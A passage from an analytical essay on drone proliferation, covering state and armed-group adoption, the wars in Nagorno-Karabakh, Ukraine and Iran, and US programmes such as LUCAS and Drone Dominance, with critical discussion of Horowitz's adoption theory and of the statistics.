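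The evidence on whether countries could use their drones is more mixed. Jordan, which is still counted among the 54 entries, bought six Chinese CH-4B drones in 2016, was reportedly unhappy with their performance, and put them up for sale. According to some reports, a Libyan militia bought them, but according to later ones they were still for sale. Jordan has reportedly withdrawn them from service. Its military may have been unable to use the drones, or the drones may simply have been poor.

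Iraq received between four and eight CH-4 drones in early 2015 and carried out its first strike with them that December. In January 2017, an Iraqi drone mistakenly killed nine allied militia fighters. By 2019, according to a US military report, crashes and maintenance problems had left only one CH-4 in working order. Iraq lacked the mechanics and crews to keep the fleet flying. It nevertheless later acquired the larger CH-5, which appeared in photographs of an Iraqi air base in January 2026.

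Drones based in a country are not always flown by its own forces. In 2026 Reuters reported Chinese and Turkish drones at a base in eastern Libya belonging to the Libyan National Army, which controls the area. That force is not known to have the expertise to fly them, and Drone Wars UK thinks contractors probably fly them. Turkey told United Nations investigators that the drones it had sent to Somalia were for Turkish use at a Turkish base. Azerbaijan ordered TB2 drones in June 2020 and was fighting with them by the autumn, so soon that Turkish contractors may have flown them. Even Poland had contractors operate its leased Reapers at first.

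Contractors weaken the link between organizational capital and the use of a weapon. A state that hires a crew can carry out strikes without changing its own recruiting or training, but it depends on the supplier to keep the crew in place. Libya and Somalia would not count as adopters under a strict standard like the one Horowitz applied to aircraft carriers.

Prestige may explain why some of the aircraft sit idle. Drone Wars UK suspects that Kazakhstan and Turkmenistan bought drones largely for show, which fits the 2022 study's finding that status-seeking states are more likely to pursue them.

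The Gillis were right that owning drones is a poor measure of the ability to use them, but inexpert owners can still do harm. Niger received six TB2 drones in 2022, before it had finished training pilots and image analysts or building a base for the drones. By January 2026 its forces were carrying out strikes, and one that apparently targeted insurgents in a crowded market killed 17 civilians. A Nigerian drone strike killed at least 85 civilians at a religious festival in December 2023. These forces have learned to launch weapons from drones but have been much worse at identifying whom they are about to hit.

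### Armed groups

The number of non-state groups that made at least one drone attack rose from six in 2018 to 91 in 2023, according to the Institute for Economics and Peace's Global Peace Index (Vision of Humanity, 2024). This is the most quoted figure for non-state actors, and Schwartz, Chin and Bartos repeat it in *Lawfare*, crediting the institute. It is based on data from ACLED, an organization that records violent events around the world. The number of states using drones rose from 16 to 40 over the same period.

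The growth rate of over 1,400 percent is best treated as approximate. ACLED reached global coverage only around 2020, so the starting figure of six may leave out groups in places it did not yet cover. Myanmar also accounts for much of the total because many small rebel groups there took up cheap drones against the junta, and each counts separately, whereas a large insurgency counts once. A group that dropped one grenade from a quadcopter also counts as much as one that launches drones every day.

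Later totals are much higher, mainly because they add up several years. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) reports 469 non-state groups that had used drones in attacks at least once in the previous five years. Vision of Humanity's *Global Peace Index 2026 Report* (2026) gives a figure of 565 armed groups between 2018 and 2025, which may include government forces. allAfrica's *Drones* put the number of African armed groups with military-grade drones at around nine in June 2025.

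| Number of groups | Period | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 91 | The single years 2018 and 2023 | Non-state groups with a drone attack that year (Vision of Humanity) |
| 469 | Five years to December 2025 | Non-state groups with any drone attack (ACLED) |
| 565 | 2018 to 2025 | Armed groups with any drone attack (Vision of Humanity) |
| About 9 | Up to June 2025 | African groups with military-grade drones (allAfrica) |

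Drones were still spreading in 2025, when 58 of ACLED's 469 groups made their first drone attack and non-state groups operated drones in at least 17 countries. In Colombia, ACLED recorded one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). Colombia's defence ministry counted none, 61 and 333 for the same years. Both counts rose each year, but the ministry's 2025 figure is more than twice ACLED's, which suggests that none of these numbers is exact. Insurgents in Africa made nearly 60 drone attacks in 2025, almost three times as many as the year before, and ADF Magazine attributes more than half of them to two groups based in Mali.

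Some armed groups have obtained drones with the backing of a state. Hezbollah flew Iranian drones over Israel as early as 2004, ten years before Horowitz's essay (Paterson and Khalil, *The ungoverned sky*, 2026). The Houthis in Yemen built a long-range programme with Iranian technical help. In Sudan's civil war, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces get drones through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates, according to ACLED findings reported in The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026).

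Other armed groups bought drones or built their own. Islamic State bought consumer quadcopters, used them to scout a Syrian air base before capturing it in 2014, and later fitted them to drop grenades and mortar shells. Rebels in Myanmar learned from online instructions and ordered parts from China. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Syrian group that overthrew the Assad government in December 2024, had its own workshops and 3D-printed components.

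Horowitz had this second route in mind when he wrote that easily bought technology would let armed groups exploit robotics. He expected the technology to come from companies such as Google and, in his larger argument, imagined China gaining from Silicon Valley's inventions. In small drones, however, the leading commercial firm was DJI, a Chinese company that came to hold about 70 percent of the world's consumer drone market.

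*The Diffusion of Military Power* had argued that links between groups helped spread suicide bombing, and there is similar evidence for drones. *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, a study of 998 armed groups between 1995 and 2019, found that a group's ties to other groups were the strongest predictor of whether it adopted drones. Iranian sponsorship, a high rate of attacks and involvement in the drug trade also predicted adoption. Ties should matter less if drones demanded almost nothing of an organization. However, the data end in 2019, before most of the growth in ACLED's figures. Myanmar's example suggests that groups can now learn online some of what they once had to learn from an ally, although a long-range programme like the Houthis' still seems to need a sponsor.

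Fewer cases are documented outside war zones. In 2018 attackers linked to defectors from Venezuela's military failed to kill President Nicolás Maduro with two explosive-laden drones. American authorities stopped two plots in 2024, one to attack a Pride parade in Phoenix and the other to destroy a power station in Nashville, and Belgian authorities foiled a plot against elected officials in 2025. The three foiled plots illustrate the danger better than the Connecticut case in Horowitz's essay because the suspects specifically planned to use armed drones. Paterson and Khalil expect domestic extremists to keep adopting drone methods from the battlefield but doubt that they can match what armies do there.

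## Drones in war since 2020 and the American lead

Two years after Horowitz warned of a robotics gap, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016) argued in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* that drones would rarely be "winning weapons" in wars between states because air defences could shoot them down. A Reaper can circle over Yemen or Pakistan's tribal areas because the militants there have no serious air defences, but it is a slow target for a state with radars and missiles. They expected some of the largest effects inside countries, where a few loyal operators could fire on crowds that ordinary troops might refuse to attack.

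Their argument applied to the drones of 2016. In *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think* (2016), a summary for War on the Rocks, they wrote that swarms, stealth or greater speed could make later drones matter more between states. They also noted that a militant group could turn a small drone into a weapon by attaching explosives, as Islamic State had done that October when it killed two Kurdish soldiers. They did not discuss armies doing this on a large scale.

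Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) developed the sceptical case in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*. Two of them, Andrea and Mauro Gilli, had criticised Horowitz's statistics on suicide bombing but agreed with him about air defences. They describe air warfare since the 1960s as a contest between hiding and finding, in which a force that the enemy finds usually suffers heavy losses. To survive, they argue, a force needs jammers, decoys, radars and skilled crews, which drones do not replace.

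The group examined the use of MALE drones in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and rejected three popular claims: that the drones favour the attacker, help the weaker side and make close combat unnecessary. In the Syrian province of Idlib in early 2020, for example, Turkish forces located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones, jammed air defence radars and attacked with Bayraktar TB2s. Once the Syrians put away their phones and sent messages on paper, Turkey lost its advantage.

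### Nagorno-Karabakh

The war that Azerbaijan launched against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in September 2020 became the best-known case for the opposite view. Azerbaijani drones destroyed around sixty air defence systems in the opening phase, and Armenia lost about a third of its tanks during the 44-day war.

The drones had a lot of help. Azerbaijan converted old An-2 light aircraft into remotely piloted decoys. Armenian crews switched on their radars to track the decoys, revealing their own positions to missiles and one-way attack drones. Turkish electronic warfare equipment blinded the radars that still worked, so the TB2s could fly in at little risk. Armenia shot down only two of them. Most of its air defence batteries were Soviet designs from the 1960s and 1970s, and some could not track small targets at all. More modern missiles and Russian jammers worked better, but they arrived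 too late and in small numbers.

Infantry fought the decisive battle. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines to the city of Shusha and fought 2,000 Armenian troops in its streets, while fog kept the drones away. Armenia surrendered after the city fell.

These details support Calcara and colleagues on close combat and on the need for jammers, decoys and trained crews. Their claim that drones do not help weaker states is less well supported. Azerbaijan spent $2.2 billion on defence in 2020 and Armenia $638 million, so the outcome is weak evidence about what drones could have done for the poorer side. They also cite Armenia's failure to turn to drones when it was losing as evidence against them, but a country can hardly build and train a drone force in 44 days. The 2016 argument still holds in a narrower form. Azerbaijan's drones beat air defences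 that were old and badly run, so a drone's vulnerability depends on the defender as well as on the aircraft.

### Ukraine's move to small and disposable drones

Ukraine's TB2s fared as the sceptics would have predicted. They destroyed Russian armoured columns early in the 2022 invasion, but they were so vulnerable that Ukraine later used them mainly for surveillance over the Black Sea, according to Fried's *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*.

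FPV drones came to account for much of the killing. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aimed for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). Most are probably FPV drones, since the news agency RBC-Ukraine (2026) reported an estimate of 8 to 9 million FPV drones for the year. It also said the large number of them had changed Russian assaults, which once involved groups of 30 to 50 soldiers.

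By October 2026, Ukraine's procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as it had by the same point in 2025, and had received almost 3.7 times as many, according to *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026). The headline overstates the increase, since receiving 3.7 times as many drones is a rise of 270 percent. The figure also covers deliveries to the state rather than all production.

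According to Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov put the drones' share of battlefield strikes at over 95 percent. The military news agency ArmyInform, in *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026), attributed 302,000 Russian casualties to Ukrainian drones between January and late October, or about 1,000 a day. Both figures come from the Ukrainian side, and strikes are not the same as casualties. If Ukraine made drones at Zelensky's rate throughout those months, it built about 27 for every casualty it claimed. Many of the rest would have hit vehicles, been used for surveillance or failed to arrive. Even so, an army that fights this way needs a very large supply of drones.

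At longer range, Russia uses one-way attack drones alongside its missiles to exhaust Ukraine's interceptors and locate its air defences (CNAS, 2024). Ukraine uses its own drones to hit targets deep inside Russia that it could not otherwise reach. Russia has since added jet-powered models and Ukraine has developed interceptor drones, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026).

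Ukraine had lost its navy by the end of 2022, yet it pushed the Russian fleet out of the western Black Sea. Fried credits cheap naval drones with this and counts around 20 Russian vessels lost, although Ukrainian missiles also sank ships. This is a better example of robots helping a weaker state than any in the three wars that Calcara and colleagues studied.

Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues that cheap drones have changed warfare through a "mass effect". The models he uses include Hughes's salvo equations, which subtract the number of incoming weapons a defender can stop from the number the attacker fires. If a defender can stop 80 at once, 20 get through from a salvo of 100 and 120 get through from a salvo of 200, so doubling the attack multiplies the hits by six.

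Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann expected swarming, in which drones coordinate with each other, to be one way past air defences. In Ukraine, large numbers of drones were effective before true swarms arrived. In early 2024, CNAS found that several human operators were coordinating the groups of drones there, probably with little use of AI.

### Precise mass and the 2026 Iran war

Horowitz now calls this way of fighting "precise mass", meaning the use of cheap, accurate and increasingly autonomous weapons in large numbers. In his account, commercial manufacturing keeps the weapons cheap, and precision guidance, a technology about fifty years old, is now available to almost any state and some armed groups. The weapons need some autonomy but not the most advanced AI.

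Horowitz and Kahn, in *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, applied the idea to the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They wrote as the American operation entered its second week, so they describe only the opening of the war. Iran had attacked Israel, American bases and other countries in the region with thousands of one-way attack drones, while its ballistic missile launches declined. By 2 March, the United Arab Emirates alone had reported being targeted by 689 drones, 174 ballistic missiles and 8 cruise missiles. Defenders shot down most of the drones, but one drone attack killed six American service members, and the barrages destroyed some American radars. The United States asked Ukraine for help because Ukrainians had years of practice defending against the same weapon.

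Horowitz and Kahn worried as much about the cost of defence as about the damage. A Shahed-136 costs between $20,000 and $50,000, and they use $35,000 for comparison. An advanced Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, so a defender who fires one at a Shahed spends about 114 times as much as the attacker. A Coyote interceptor costs $125,000, which lowers the ratio to about 3.6 to 1.

Interception raises the attacker's cost per hit. Horowitz and Kahn note that defenders in Ukraine can often stop up to 80 percent of a barrage. At that rate, an attacker must send five Shaheds, worth $175,000 in total, for one to arrive. A defender who fires one interceptor at each of the five spends $20 million on Patriots or $625,000 on Coyotes.

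These ratios leave out the value of what the defender is protecting. A $4 million shot is worth it if it saves a radar or a barracks worth far more, and a rich country can afford a bad ratio for some time. The ratios also leave out strikes on launchers, each of which prevents all later attacks from the launcher it destroys. Horowitz and Kahn think the high cost of interception explains why Iran's launchers were such a high priority. They expected those strikes to work better against ballistic missiles, leaving Iran to rely more on drones.

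The shortage of Patriot interceptors may matter more than their price. Lockheed made about 600 in 2025, fewer than the drones the Emirates reported in the first three days. It hoped to make 2,000 a year by 2027. An interceptor fired at a drone cannot be used against a ballistic missile, which a Coyote cannot stop. Zelensky said that countries in the Middle East had used more Patriots in three days than Ukraine had since 2022.

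### American programmes after the essay

The United States entered that war with a copy of its opponent's drone, whereas twelve years earlier Horowitz had worried mostly about other countries copying American aircraft.

The X-47B, whose carrier landing opened the essay, refuelled in mid-air in 2015 and then stopped flying. The Navy had planned to follow it with an armed carrier drone, UCLASS, but in 2016 it turned that programme into a tanker, later named the MQ-25 Stingray, and in 2018 it chose Boeing to build it. The Navy wanted a tanker because its fighters were spending many flights refuelling one another, but the decision left carrier strikes to pilots. China displayed a version of the Sharp Sword in a 2019 parade. The US Air Force has since returned to armed drones with its collaborative combat aircraft, which are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters and to survive where a Reaper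 would not.

Between 2022 and 2024, Horowitz worked at the Pentagon, where he directed the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office and served as deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities. He discusses these posts in *Are We Ready?*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast from late 2025. While he was there, several offices launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems in the Indo-Pacific by August 2025. Horowitz said that Replicator had some successes, but that critics questioned both its technology and its funding. He had argued for ten times as much money. He graded the Pentagon C+ to B- on adopting new technology.

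The Pentagon began buying small attack drones in quantity through its Drone Dominance Program, which started in 2025 and aims to acquire more than 200,000 by 2027. Companies compete in trials called Gauntlets, in which soldiers fly the drones. The first trial led to orders for about 30,000 drones and the second, in late summer 2026, to plans for about 60,000 more, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*. Only 24 percent of the drones in the first trial reached 10 kilometres, while all 11 models in the second trial's long-distance test reached 15.

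Production has been slower. The contracts from the first trial called for full delivery within four and a half months. Roblin (2026) reported in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that after more than five months, the programme's website showed 13,440 of 22,320 drones delivered, and that only three of 11 companies had finished. At the rate Zelensky gave, Ukraine makes as many drones as the programme's entire goal of 200,000 in about a week.

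LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed-136, reached the field faster. It went through the Pentagon's acquisition system in 18 months, arrived in the Middle East in December 2025 and first saw combat in the opening strikes on Iran, as Simkins (2026) reported in *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*. The American commander in the region called it indispensable. By November 2026 the Pentagon had sent more than 1,300 one-way attack drones to the region that year, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). Russia's advertised goal for its version of the Shahed is up to 1,000 a day. Although this compares a target with actual deliveries to one region, the difference in scale is clear.

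The Army also plans to use LUCAS against targets that could include enemy warships, according to *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026). The robotics company Machina has a $9 million contract to show that it can build the drone in small factories near the front, as Altman (2026) reported in *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*.

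All this still receives only a small part of American defence spending. In March 2026 Horowitz and Kahn estimated that less than 0.5 percent goes to fielding precise mass. They do not show their calculation, the figure depends on which weapons are counted, and Horowitz had lobbied for more of this spending while in office. But the true share would have to be many times their estimate to make up a large part of the budget.

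### The United States, China, Russia and Ukraine

Whether the United States still leads depends on the type of drone.

| | United States | China | Russia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced reusable drones | Large Reaper fleet; new drones to fly with fighters | Stealthy Sharp Sword; armed MALE drones for export | Orion, after long development; imports from Iran | Mostly Turkish TB2s, now largely for surveillance |
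| Cheap mass-produced drones | About 90,000 small attack drones ordered or planned under Drone Dominance | Investing in cheap weapons; dominates the consumer market | Millions of FPV drones a year; goal of up to 1,000 Shahed-type drones a day | About 10 million drones a year |
| Components | Shortage of parts made outside China | Main source of cheap parts | Depends on Chinese parts | Depends on Chinese parts |

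The United States is well ahead of Russia and Ukraine in advanced drones. Its position against China is harder to judge, because China has not used its best drones in a war. Horowitz considers China the most severe military challenge to the United States in his lifetime, though he thinks the Americans are still far ahead under the sea. In *The Navy Needs Precise Mass and Here Is How to Get There* (2026), he added that China was investing in both cheap weapons like Iran's and sophisticated anti-ship missiles, but he gave no production figures.

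The United States is far behind both Russia and Ukraine in cheap drones. Some of that difference reflects need, since a drone that flies 15 kilometres is vital in a trench war but of limited use across the Pacific, where a longer-range weapon such as LUCAS matters more. China's strongest advantage is in components. Russia and Ukraine both build their drones with Chinese motors, batteries and electronics. Since China already supplies parts to both sides of the largest drone war, it could presumably equip its own forces quickly.

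### Organizational resistance and other causes

In his May 2026 article, Horowitz still considered organization the "primary barrier to adoption" in the Navy, which prefers large ships and its established ways of buying them. One of his examples is the Large Unmanned Surface Vessel, a robot ship that the Navy wanted to be able to carry a crew. Space for beds, kitchens and air conditioning helped push the price of the first one to $500 million before the Navy changed course. The Defiant, a smaller experimental ship with no room for a crew, cost about $25 million without weapons or mission equipment. The ships differ too much in size for crew space to explain the whole difference in price, but the old assumption that a ship should have room for a crew did make the robot ship more expensive.

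Industrial capacity limits the Navy too. Nearly all the large American shipyards are full for several years. Industry builds 1.2 Virginia-class submarines a year, but the Navy needs two. Horowitz argues that yacht builders could make medium-sized robot ships, and that the Navy therefore has unused capacity for these vessels.

Organizational resistance explains much less about the shortage of small drones. The Pentagon had money, signed contracts and a public deadline, but deliveries still came late. Roblin blames a law that bars the American military from using Chinese components, which leaves manufacturers competing for scarce motors, batteries, sensors and chips. He thinks the ban makes sense for security reasons. Officials knew about the shortage and designed the contracts partly to give suppliers a reason to expand. The military's earlier neglect probably contributed, since it bought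 few small drones and so gave companies little reason to make the parts.

The quick arrival of LUCAS also counts against the idea that the Pentagon resists all robots. But LUCAS replaced no pilots or ships, and in its first year it took little money from other programs. Adoption capacity theory predicts stronger resistance if cheap weapons begin to compete with fighters and destroyers for a large share of the budget. The Pentagon plans to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, which would give drones a four-star commander to argue for them.
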